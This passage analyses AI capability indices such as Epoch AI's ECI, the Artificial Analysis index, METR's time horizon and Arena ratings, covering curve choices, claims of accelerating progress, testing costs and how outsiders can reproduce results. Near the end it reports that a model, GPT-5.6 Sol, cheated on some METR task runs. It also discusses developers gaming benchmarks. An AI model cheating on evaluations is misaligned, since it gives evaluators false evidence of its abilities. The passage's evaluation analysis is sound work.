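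Averaging tests of different difficulty delays this effect but doesn't remove it. The average over all three tests rose by 22, 22 and 19 points from one model to the next, and the fifth model would add 11. A weighted composite could therefore show a slowdown that comes only from the ceiling of its tests.

A latent-trait model corrects for this by treating gains near 0% and 100% as larger than they look. On a test with a slope of 1, the S-curve makes a rise from 88% to 95% worth about as much as one from 50% to 73%. This equivalence is an assumption, and it may not hold if, for example, some of the last few percent of questions are faulty.

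The cut-off straight line that Ho and colleagues tried as an alternative treats every percentage point between the limits as worth the same. On the same data, with ten-fold cross-validation, the results were:

| Curve | $R^2$ | Typical error | Implied steps between M1 and M4 on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 0.864 | 9.9 points | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Straight line with limits | 0.868 | 9.7 points | 26, 35, 19 |

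The last column applies the two curves to the invented scores because Ho and colleagues compared only how well the curves fit, not how they space real models. The curves fit almost equally well, although AIC and BIC, two standard criteria which they also calculated, favour the S-curve. The choice between two about equally plausible curves can therefore change whether progress on a single test appears to have slowed.

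Different curves disagree much less when there are several overlapping tests. If we fit straight lines of equal slope to the eight scores that M1 to M4 got on tests A, B and C, the steps are 29, 30 and 27, which is nearly even, because M4 scores near the ceiling of B but in the middle range of C. Without C, the steps would be 29, 34 and 19, and the slowdown at the end would return. So the choice of curve matters most for the newest models, until someone publishes tests hard enough for them.

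A more fundamental objection is that both fits assume every test's curve has the same shape. If someone stretched the scale so that each unit above GPT-4's level counted double, and adjusted every test's curve to match, the predicted scores would not change. Only the assumption that all tests share one simple curve rules out the new scale, and nobody has shown that this assumption holds for real benchmarks. Without it, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

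AI capability has no agreed external reference like the boiling point of water, which can be used to check a thermometer. Comparing scales doesn't settle which steps are equal. In METR's original data, the time horizon rose 46 minutes in the four months from o3 to GPT-5, compared with 39 minutes in the five years from GPT-2 to o1. If every minute of horizon represented the same amount of capability, AI would have improved more in those four months than in those five years. On the ECI scale, o3 and GPT-5 are only about 3 points apart, while o1 is 16 points above GPT-4. Taking the logarithm of the horizon makes the two measures roughly agree, but that is also a choice about which steps to call equal.

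Users' impressions don't clearly support the ECI scale either. When Ho and colleagues added older models to their data, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was 0.6 units and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was 1.0, but many users felt that the first jump was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump feel smaller, and that sparse data may have distorted the estimate of the first. Both explanations are plausible, but it's hard to say what observation would show that the scale itself was wrong.

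Distances between models are still meaningful, since any reasonable curve would put GPT-5 much further above GPT-4 than GPT-5 Pro is above GPT-5. But a claim that one gain was twice as large as another, or that progress became twice as fast, depends on the assumed curve as well as the scores.

### The claim that progress sped up in 2024

The best-known claim of this kind is that the top ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI took the 17 models that had the highest ECI when they came out between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 dates for the breakpoint. The best fit put it at 8 April 2024, with the score rising 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. That is an increase of 85%, slightly below the headline figure.

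A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the 17 points, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. Resampling all the models gave 90% intervals from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. There is therefore better evidence that some acceleration occurred than for how large it was.

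Other estimates are similar:

| Analysis | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models since 2023 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| The same, with older models | | | about 1.7 | mid-2024 |
| Epoch AI, ECI | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon, as Ho and colleagues cite it | doubling in 7 months | doubling in 4 months | 1.75 | 2024 |
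| METR's time horizon, as Epoch AI fits it | | | 1.4 | October 2024 |

The first three use the same equation and largely the same scores, and the last two use METR's data, so these are not five independent confirmations.

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which models' capabilities rose steadily and then faster, for example from the start of 2027, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, fitted the latent-trait model, and looked for a breakpoint in the estimated capabilities of the record-setting models. With moderate noise, they could detect a doubling of pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

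However, the method raised many false alarms. When the simulated pace never changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose the pace really doubled in 20 out of 100 checks, and the method detects all 20. At the average rate, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only two in five alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further study. The historical ratio of 1.95 was just below their threshold of 2, so it wouldn't have counted as a detection.

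The simulations were also an easier test than real data because their scores came from the same S-curve that the method fits. They can't show how the method performs if the curve is wrong or if new tests measure different skills. Ho and colleagues add that they looked for only one breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be more gradual.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date, predict scores up to six months ahead. It tests them on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index of WeirdML V2, a later version of the machine-learning benchmark.

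The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data don't establish what form the acceleration took.

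WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools on that test, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores for models from before the change, which makes a break hard to detect.

The ECI breakpoint is in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Reasoning models could still have caused the acceleration, because the method probably explains the early date. In the separate lines that Epoch AI fitted to its September 2026 data, reasoning models start about 5 points above the trend of the others. The breakpoint method uses two lines that have to meet, so it can't represent such a jump and has to put the bend earlier. Extended backwards, the steeper reasoning-model line would cross the other one in February 2024.

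### Could both measures share an artefact?

ECI and METR's horizon both show an acceleration in 2024 and so seem to support each other, but sceptics object that both may reflect a change in the tests. METR's task set combined a group of very short software tasks with a group of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, the same gain in ability raises the success rate more once models start to solve them. METR's curve has one slope per model, so it can't be steeper for long tasks than for short ones. A steady improvement could then look like an acceleration.

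ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, which should account for such differences if the fit estimates the slopes correctly. But if the fit estimated a new benchmark's slope 20% too low, the gaps between models on that benchmark would look 25% too large.

A change in the skills being tested would be harder to correct. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in 2024 or later, and many of these test mathematics, coding or tool use. Many of the older ones test common sense or reading. If reasoning had always improved by 16 points a year and every other skill by 8, an index that first measured mostly the other skills and later mostly reasoning would show its pace doubling, even though no skill had sped up.

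This objection is plausible, but it doesn't explain everything. Reasoning models did much better than other models of the same period on the same tests. In the ECI data from late 2025, for example, o1 (December 2024) scored 142, while GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released two months later, scored 137. A change of tests over time can't produce a gap between models from the same period, though tests that happen to suit reasoning models could make it look larger. WeirdML is the closest thing to a control because it is a single benchmark. Its steady trend is consistent with both the objection and Epoch AI's explanation that training had neglected this kind of task.

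Epoch AI warns against generalising. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically and easily used for training. It is reasonable to conclude that progress on such tasks became faster during 2024, but much less certain that AI's general capability grew at nearly twice the old pace.

### The latest rate

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The rise was close to a straight line, so the pace had increased once and then stayed about the same. Extending the line gives 170 for the end of 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. GPT-6 Astra's 166 in September was close to the line. The 174 on Globaia's later chart would be near the top of the interval, but that chart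 also gives GPT-4 a different value, so a reader can't take the higher figure as a sign of further acceleration.

At the conversion from ECI's launch, 5 points per doubling, a rise of 14 points a year would mean that time horizons double about every four months. METR's trend since 2024 has a doubling time of about 90 days, which is four doublings a year, or about 3.5 ECI points per doubling. The launch conversion may therefore understate the time horizons of newer models.

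## What each method costs to build and maintain

A capability index has four kinds of cost: running models on tests, making the tests, human labour such as timing people or checking results, and analysing the scores. The makers of each index do the analysis themselves, and it costs little under any method. The other three costs fall on different people:

| | Running models | Making tests | Human labour |
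|---|---|---|---|
| AA index | Artificial Analysis | Mostly other companies and researchers | Staff who review failed runs |
| ECI | Developers, leaderboards and Epoch AI | Mostly others, but Epoch AI for FrontierMath | Staff who collect and check scores |
| Arena ratings | Arena | Visitors, who write the prompts | Visitors, who vote |
| METR's time horizon | METR | Mostly METR | Skilled people paid to attempt the tasks, and staff who check suspicious runs |

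A ranking such as mean win rate costs about as much as the table of scores behind it.

### Running models for the AA index

To get the number of attempts per model, we can multiply each test's number of tasks by the number of repeats that Artificial Analysis lists. For version 5.0.1 the total is 6,252:

| Kind of work | Attempts per model | Share of index weight |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with tools: AutomationBench-AA (657), FrontierCode (396), Terminal-Bench-Science (210), CritPt (200), Terminal-Bench (198), AA-Briefcase (91) | 1,752 | 70% |
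| Questions about long documents: GDP.pdf | 500 | 5% |
| Single answers: AA-Omniscience (3,000), HLE-Diamond (1,000) | 4,000 | 25% |

The runs with tools probably account for most of the expense. On AA-Briefcase a model can take up to 500 turns per task, running code and reading the results, while an AA-Omniscience question needs only one answer. GDP.pdf is also expensive because there is so much to read and grade. Its documents total 4,592 pages, so a model that works through them five times reads about 23,000 pages, and AI graders then check 6,375 criteria.

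Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives the total cost of running version 4.0 of the index on several models in April:

| Model and effort setting | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | $4,800 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | about $1,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (non-reasoning) | about $1,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about $900 |
| GPT-5.5 (low) | about $500 |

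Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, GPT-5.5 at medium effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all got the same index value, but Claude cost about five times as much to test as Gemini. Each effort setting also needs its own run. GPT-5.5 had five settings, and testing five on version 5.0.1 would take over 31,000 attempts.

Since June, Artificial Analysis has also published a cost per task. These are some of its figures, all at high or maximum effort:

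| Model | Version 4.1 (June) | Version 4.3 (September) | Version 5.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.04 | | |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.99 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.78 | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | $3.25 | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | $3.26 | $6.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | $7.63 | $13.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | | | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | | $10.04 |

Multiplying these figures by 6,252 could greatly overstate the cost of a full run. Artificial Analysis introduced the measure as total cost divided by the number of tasks, but now describes it on its home page as a weighted average. If the weights are those of the index, runs with tools count for 70% of the average but make up only 28% of the attempts. In that case, if runs with tools all cost the same and everything else were free, multiplying by 6,252 would overstate the total by a factor of 2.5.

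When Artificial Analysis adds a test to the index, it has to run that test on every model that is to keep a current total. Version 5.0 kept four tests, so their results could carry over, but FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and the revised CritPt together needed 806 new runs with tools per model. That is about 12,000 runs for the 15 models that Raschka found with a total on 2 November, and it would have been about 70,000 for all 87 models with pages at Artificial Analysis. The expense may be one reason so many older models had no total on the new version. Changing the weights requires no new runs, and changing a grader usually requires only the models' stored answers.

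Artificial Analysis funds this work by selling subscriptions, which start at $3,000 a quarter, and help with benchmarking. It helped Anthropic evaluate a model before release, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). It saves money by using tests that others made, such as Zapier's AutomationBench, Surge AI's GDP.pdf and the software company Cognition's FrontierCode. It built AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience itself.

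### Why ECI is cheap to calculate

ECI needs no new model runs, and the least-squares fit takes seconds. The Bayesian fit uses the same kind of data but probably takes longer, because it produces thousands of draws. Ho and colleagues call their approach "extremely cheap to implement" and contrast it with Elo ratings, which need a crowd to supply comparisons.

The approach is cheap because other people have already paid for most of the scores it uses. Filling the empty cells in the table that Ho and colleagues used would have taken another 5,478 evaluations. Some of these could not have been run, because developers withdraw old models.

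Epoch AI pays to run some evaluations itself, testing most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and OTIS Mock AIME and 8 times on MATH Level 5. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of such runs by combining Epoch AI's records of how many tokens models used with price lists from Artificial Analysis. Among models that at some point offered the best GPQA Diamond score for their price, the median cost of going through the questions once was $0.08, so 16 repeats would cost $1.28. The best models cost more, but repeating a short question set is still affordable. SWE-bench Verified, however, cost thousands of dollars to run for some models. Epoch AI therefore uses outside results for tests that would be "prohibitively expensive" to run itself.

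Collecting these results takes staff time because someone has to find each score, record its source, and work out which version of the model it belongs to. When Gundlach and colleagues combined their two sources, they left out results that didn't specify the model's version or whose model names they couldn't match.

Epoch AI funds its benchmarking mainly through philanthropic grants and donations, along with some commissioned work. Google DeepMind funded the paper by Ho and colleagues, and two DeepMind staff were co-authors. ECI therefore depends on AI developers for some of its funding and many of its scores.

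### Timing people for METR's scale

METR needed 1,368 runs to test a model on Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks with six attempts at each, compared with 1,752 runs with tools in the AA index. But METR also has to find out how long each task takes people. It does this only once per task, because it can reuse the human time for every later model.

Measuring how long people take is expensive for long tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. One successful attempt at each of the 31 would take at least 248 hours. Three successes per task would take at least 1,488 hours if half of all attempts failed and failures took as long as successes. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, that comes to about $149,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks or finding people who can do them.

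The cost of timing people on tasks grows as models improve, because measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks. If horizons double every four months, METR needs tasks eight times as long after a year, and timing one person on one task costs eight times as much. A 160-hour task also takes one person about a month of full-time work, during which the horizon would grow by about 19%.

Asking experts to estimate the times is much cheaper, but METR would rely on estimates mostly for the longest tasks, which largely determine the horizons of the best models. If experts consistently underestimated how long these tasks take, the latest horizons would be too short and the trend would look slower than it was.

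### Relying on visitors' votes

Arena's visitors supply prompts and votes without pay, but each vote requires answers from two models. Visitors get these answers free, which gives them a reason to use the site.

Precise ratings need many votes, because a rating's error shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. After 1,000 votes, the error is about 22 points. Halving it takes 4,000 votes in total, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 19,000. If all the contests in the audit by Singh and colleagues were spread evenly, each model would have only about 16,500.

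New and old models therefore have to share a limited number of votes. Retiring old models or showing them less often frees votes for new ones, but it weakens the links between old and new models that a long trend needs. Paying people for extra votes could slightly change what the ratings measure, because paid voters might type different prompts and prefer different answers.

### Why testing the best models costs more each year

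Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. But the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

The price of running a model can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises. In an example from the paper, the price falls to a tenth of what it was, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, so setting the new record costs ten times as much as before.

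The range of 3 to 18 is a rough estimate because it comes from only seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two tests. Across all the models in the data, testing costs stayed about the same or rose. The analysis leaves out newer agent tests, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as "becoming prohibitively expensive".

More recent figures from Artificial Analysis show how much the cost depends on the choice of tests. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra cost $3.26 per task in early September. Seven weeks later, on version 5.0, it cost $6.24, or 1.9 times as much. The cost of Fable 5.1 rose by a factor of 1.7. Most of this increase probably came from the harder tests.

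Token prices and token use can also move in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4 but used about 40% fewer tokens, so running the index on it cost about 20% more ($2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$). A model can come close to the record score at a much lower cost. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on version 5.0, three points below Claude Opus 5.5's record, at about an eighth of the cost per task.

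Higher spending can also make the trend steeper. Among models that offered the best GPQA Diamond scores for their price, Gundlach and colleagues found that the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year after they controlled for the cost of running the test. About half of the progress in this group was therefore associated with higher spending. Controlling for cost made no difference for the seven record-setting models alone, but seven models are too few to settle the question. The effect was much smaller on the other two benchmarks.

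### Asking fewer questions

One way to save money is adaptive testing, which chooses each question according to how the model did on the previous ones. If a model has already solved several hard problems, an easy one adds almost no information. In item response theory, the information that a question provides about a model's ability is

$$\mathcal{I} = \alpha^2\,p(1-p)$$

where $\alpha$ is the question's slope and $p$ is the model's predicted chance of answering correctly. At $p = 0.5$ the product $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, while at $p = 0.95$ it is 0.0475. With equal slopes, the first question is therefore worth about five of the second. An adaptive test starts from a typical ability, asks the most informative question, updates its estimate, and repeats these steps until it reaches a set number of questions.

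*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tested this on WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. It used one general ability and three others instead of a single ability. After a new model had answered 16 questions, the method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points, which fell below 6 points after 128 questions.

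The number of questions is a poor measure of cost, because some need far more tokens than others. For example, a question about errors in data tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues divided each question's information by its expected number of tokens and chose the questions with the highest ratio. This cut the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing only the cheapest questions didn't work well.

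With an error of 7 points, we can distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but we can't rank the leaders. Errors on different tasks would partly cancel out in an index, but only one point separated the top two models on the AA index in October.

The savings also depend on a lot of earlier testing. In each trial, Krumdick and colleagues used 55 models to estimate the questions' difficulties and slopes, which required about 6 million answers. No extra testing is needed if the makers of an index have already tested those models on every question. But they can't choose questions this way from a new test until enough models have taken it.

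The method may not work as well for a new frontier model. Krumdick and colleagues chose the ten models for each trial at random, so the other 55 usually included models of similar strength. They didn't check whether older models' answers are enough to estimate the ability of a newer, stronger model. If all 55 models fail a question, the fit can show that the question is hard but not how hard, so a correct answer from a new model gives little indication of how far ahead that model is. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too.

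### Reduced testing in practice

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports a test over time, but only on successive versions of one AI agent that answers questions about data. The agent's benchmark had 519 questions and took about three hours to run. She and Lin calibrated several methods on 287 earlier runs, then tried to predict the full scores of 287 later runs from their results on some of the questions. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

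| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| A fixed set covering all levels of difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive testing with one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive testing with several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

Adaptive testing that measured several abilities was the most accurate, but even randomly chosen questions did fairly well. The developers chose fixed sets, which let them run all the questions in parallel, while an adaptive test has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question. Asking every version the same questions also makes it easier to see what changed.

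The fixed set also worked for five other families of agents without recalibration. With 200 questions, its average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for randomly chosen questions. Calibrating it on 14 runs from a single day worked about as well as using all four weeks. She and Lin think this may be because the agent was mature and changed little from day to day. A new frontier model can differ much more from its predecessors. For their own setting, She and Lin recommend recalibrating after major changes and occasionally running the full benchmark to check the error.

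Artificial Analysis already uses a simple form of reduced testing on CritPt by running only the 40 hard problems, which cuts attempts per model from 350 to 200. Saving money on the other expensive tests is harder because they have few tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70, and its standard error is already about as large as Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on that test. Using a random half of the tasks would increase that error by about 40%.

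## What an outsider needs to reproduce the number

Cost limits who can check an index, because few outsiders can afford to run a frontier model on thousands of tasks. But some checks cost almost nothing, and others are impossible at any price because the makers keep their tests private. An outsider can check a published value in four ways:

- Recalculate it, by repeating the arithmetic or the statistical fit on the published scores.
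- Rerun the tests, by giving the same model the same tasks under the same conditions.
- Regrade the answers, by having someone else judge what the model produced.
- Contest the choice of tests, by working out what the index would show with other tests or weights.

These checks reveal different mistakes. Recalculating could have revealed the error in the fit that METR corrected in March 2026, but it can't reveal that a test marks right answers as wrong. The table shows what each check requires for the AA index, ECI, METR's time horizon and Arena's ratings.

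| | Recalculate | Rerun | Regrade | Contest the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA index | Ten published scores and a calculator | Possible for public tests, 40% of the weight | The models' answers and the grading criteria | New weights for the published scores |
| ECI | Public data and statistical software | Possible for the public benchmarks, if the models are still available | Depends on the benchmark | A new fit with benchmarks added or removed |
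| Time horizon | Each task's human time and the result of every run | The tasks, the harness and, for a full check, people to time | Full records of the runs, to look for cheating | New tasks with human times |
| Arena ratings | The votes | New votes, which come from other visitors with other prompts | The prompts and both answers, but there is no answer key | A new fit on selected prompts |

### Adding up the AA index

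Recalculating the AA index means multiplying ten scores by their weights, which takes a few minutes.

The harder part is choosing the right scores, since several tests have more than one. The index uses accuracy and the non-hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience, not the net score that Artificial Analysis also calculates by subtracting points for wrong answers. For CritPt, it uses only the score on the 40 hard problems. Using GPT-6 Astra's score on all 70 could raise its total by up to 1.2 points, enough to affect the order of the leading models.

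A recomputed total can be slightly off even with the right scores, because the AA-Briefcase rating on a model's page can differ from the frozen rating used in the index. Raschka therefore copies the official totals and warns readers not to reconstruct them from his category scores.

For Mistral Large 4, the discrepancy was at most 0.15 index points after allowing for rounding. If nothing else changed, the model's rating therefore can't have risen by more than about 20 Elo points since the freeze.

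### How much of the AA index outsiders can rerun

Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts, turn limits and software versions, and its agent harness is open source. An outsider can therefore repeat its procedure, but can't reproduce its results on tests with private tasks or answers.

| Evaluation | Weight | What is private | What grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Tasks, apart from a public sample | AI judges |
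| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Questions, apart from a public sample | An AI judge |
| FrontierCode | 15% | The tests that check the code | Programs and an AI judge |
| CritPt | 10% | Solutions, and which 40 problems count | An outside grading server |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Tasks | Programs |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Nothing | Programs |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Nothing | Programs |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Nothing | An AI judge |
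| GDP.pdf | 5% | Nothing | An AI judge |

The five tests with private parts make up 60% of the weight. AI judges help grade five tests, not the same five, that also make up 60%. Only the two Terminal-Bench tests are both public and graded entirely by programs, so an outsider can rerun just 25% of the index without private material or an AI judge.

CritPt is a special case because its official grading server belongs to neither the outsider nor Artificial Analysis. Suppose an outsider learns from the server that a model solved 21 of the 70 problems. If the outsider doesn't know which 40 problems make up the hard subset, the model's score on that subset could be anywhere from 0 to 52.5%, a range of more than 5 index points. Most of the 21 are probably easy problems, so the score is probably in the lower half of that range.

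Two testers can get different scores from the same public test. Surge AI, the company that made the GDP.pdf test, sends models the original PDF files and uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Artificial Analysis instead extracts the text and adds page images for models that can read them, to keep a developer's own document tools from affecting the score. It uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, even though the tasks are the same. To check a GDP.pdf score, an outsider therefore has to use the same document processing and judge as well as the same questions.

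### The case for private tests

Artificial Analysis doubled the private share of the index to 40% in version 4.2 to make it harder to game. But keeping tests private also prevents outsiders from rerunning them or finding their mistakes.

Private tests can contain mistakes. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors. Only 600 of the original 6,000 questions were public, so outsiders could have checked at most a tenth of them for errors.

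Private tests are also not completely secret, because Artificial Analysis has to send the tasks to servers run by the developer or a cloud company to test a proprietary model. The developer may be able to see the tasks, even if the answers and grading criteria stay private. Privacy protects a test best when the tasks alone are of little use for training, or when the developer promises not to keep them.

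One compromise is to publish questions once they leave the index. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 public questions when it built the new version of AA-Omniscience, so their publication can no longer affect the index. If it also published the other questions it has retired, outsiders could look for mistakes in how it wrote and graded them, and developers still would not see the current test. Artificial Analysis could also let an independent auditor see the private material, so that readers would not have to rely only on Artificial Analysis.

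### AI judges

Rerunning a test with an AI judge requires the same judge, which may no longer be available because developers retire old models. AA-Briefcase has six judge settings to reproduce, split into two panels. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview decide whether submissions meet the criteria. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash compare pairs of submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis assigns each decision to one judge from the relevant panel and always uses the same judge for a given criterion, so an exact repeat also requires the list of assignments.

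The panels are meant to limit favouritism towards models from the judge's own family. Suppose a judge prefers its own family's work 60% of the time when both submissions are equally good. As the only judge, it would give that family a 70-point Elo advantage. If it makes a third of the comparisons and two impartial judges make the rest, the family's win rate falls to 53.3% and its advantage to 23 points. A panel therefore reduces the bias to about a third. It doesn't reduce biases that all three judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

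Regrading could also give different results because the judges don't see all the source material. The GDP.pdf judge gets the question, the answer and one criterion, but not the document. The AA-Briefcase judges don't get the source files that a submission cites, and their instructions are to check only that citations are present, specific and well-formed. A convincing citation of something the source doesn't contain could therefore pass, unless another criterion covers the error. To find such errors, an expert would need both the private files and the models' submissions.

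Outsiders can do this kind of check for GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond because the questions are public. They could run a model, have experts grade a random sample of its answers, and compare the experts' grades with the AI judge's. If the judge and the experts disagree on 5% of a sample of 400 answers, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 3% and 7%.

### Rebuilding ECI

Epoch AI said in June 2026 that the code for ECI was in a public repository, and Ho and colleagues link to the code for their paper. Epoch AI lists this repository, benchmark-stitching, among its public ones. These links are older than the November change to a Bayesian fit, so an outsider needs to check which method the code contains. If it has only the least-squares fit, Epoch AI describes the Bayesian fit in enough detail to write it from scratch.

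The scores have to be prepared before the fit. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Where a model has scores at several effort settings or from several providers, Epoch AI takes the highest one on each benchmark. It then rescales scores to allow for guessing and for known errors in the tests. If $g$ is the score from random guessing and $c$ is the highest score that the errors allow, a natural way to do this is

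$$x' = \frac{x - g}{c - g}$$

An outsider needs to rescale scores so that random guessing gives 0% and the highest achievable score gives 100%. On a four-option test without errors, a score of 70% becomes $(70-25)/(100-25) = 60\%$. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the original FrontierMath Tier 4 at 40%, so the ceiling is 60% and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% becomes 63%. Someone who skipped this step would treat the model as having failed most of the valid problems. If a model has scores on both the original and the corrected version of a FrontierMath test, the fit uses only the corrected version's score.

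The Bayesian fit uses PyMC, a free software package, to run four chains, each a random walk through plausible values for all the unknowns. The fit sets its internal scale by requiring the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to multiply to one. A pilot run of 1,000 draws per chain measures how strongly the unknowns are correlated. The main run uses these correlations to explore the plausible values more efficiently and produces another 1,000 draws per chain. Without the pilot, the fit would need about 12,000 draws per chain.

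Epoch AI accepts a fit only if the chains agree closely, the sampler reports no numerical failures, and every unknown has an effective sample size of at least 400, meaning its draws contain at least as much information as 400 independent ones. If a fit fails these checks, they rerun it with more draws.

The method uses random draws, so two correct rebuilds won't match exactly, but they should be very close. Suppose a model's 90% interval is 5 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5. With 400 independent draws, the random error in its published average is about $1.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.08$ points. If a rebuild differs from Epoch AI's value by a whole point, the cause is almost certainly different data or rules rather than chance.

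Epoch AI's description of the Bayesian method requires four scores between 10% and 90%, but its list of benchmarks mentions only a minimum of four scores, so it isn't entirely clear which rule applies. ECI has also grown from 41 benchmarks in June to 59 now, so reproducing an old value requires the scores and code from when it was calculated. The people who built the four-ability version also rebuilt the single-scale index, and got different values partly because they used other benchmarks and treated each effort setting as a separate model.

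An outsider can check individual predictions without rebuilding the index. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists benchmark scores beside ECI values. For example, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an ECI of 142.0 and scores 78% on OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on the original FrontierMath. With a benchmark's difficulty and slope, anyone can calculate the score that the index predicts and compare it with the actual score.

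### The scores behind ECI

Recalculating ECI doesn't test the scores that go into it. These come from three kinds of source:

| Source | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own runs | 13 | FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI, FrontierCode, METR's time horizon |
| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande |

About a quarter of the benchmarks rely on developers' own reports, which can be selective. Most of these benchmarks are old and public, so an outsider can rerun them on any model that is still available.

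Developers can also train for particular tests, which Epoch AI acknowledges can lead it to overestimate some models. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect in a comparison, which put models 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report.

They fitted the reported and unreported benchmarks separately. Separate fits have separate scales, so they put one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, then repeated the analysis with different anchors.

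The benchmarks were also split at random, 100 times for each anchor, to see whether chance could explain the difference. The p-values, the probability of a difference at least this large from a random split, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

However, the test could have missed a fairly large effect. If the differences between random splits are normally distributed, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that a difference had to reach about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant. The threshold within that range depends on whether the test counts differences in one direction or both.

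This comparison would also barely detect some kinds of gaming. If every model gained equally from training for a benchmark, the benchmark would look easier. If only one developer trained for the tests, averaging over all models would dilute the effect. Developers can also train for a benchmark without reporting a score on it, which would contaminate the comparison group. The result is therefore some evidence against a large advantage on reported benchmarks in 2025, but it doesn't rule out gaming by a particular developer or on a particular model.

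### Checking time horizons and votes

METR's fit has only two unknowns per model, so recalculating a horizon is easy for anyone who has the human completion time for each task and the result of each run. Rerunning the model takes more work, and repeating the human timings would take even more. But an outsider could time only the long tasks whose human times METR estimated, since those estimates are the weakest part of the scale.

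GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended mostly on how METR graded runs in which the model cheated. To check those grades, an outsider needs full records of what the model did in each run, because a list of successes and failures doesn't show which successes came from cheating.

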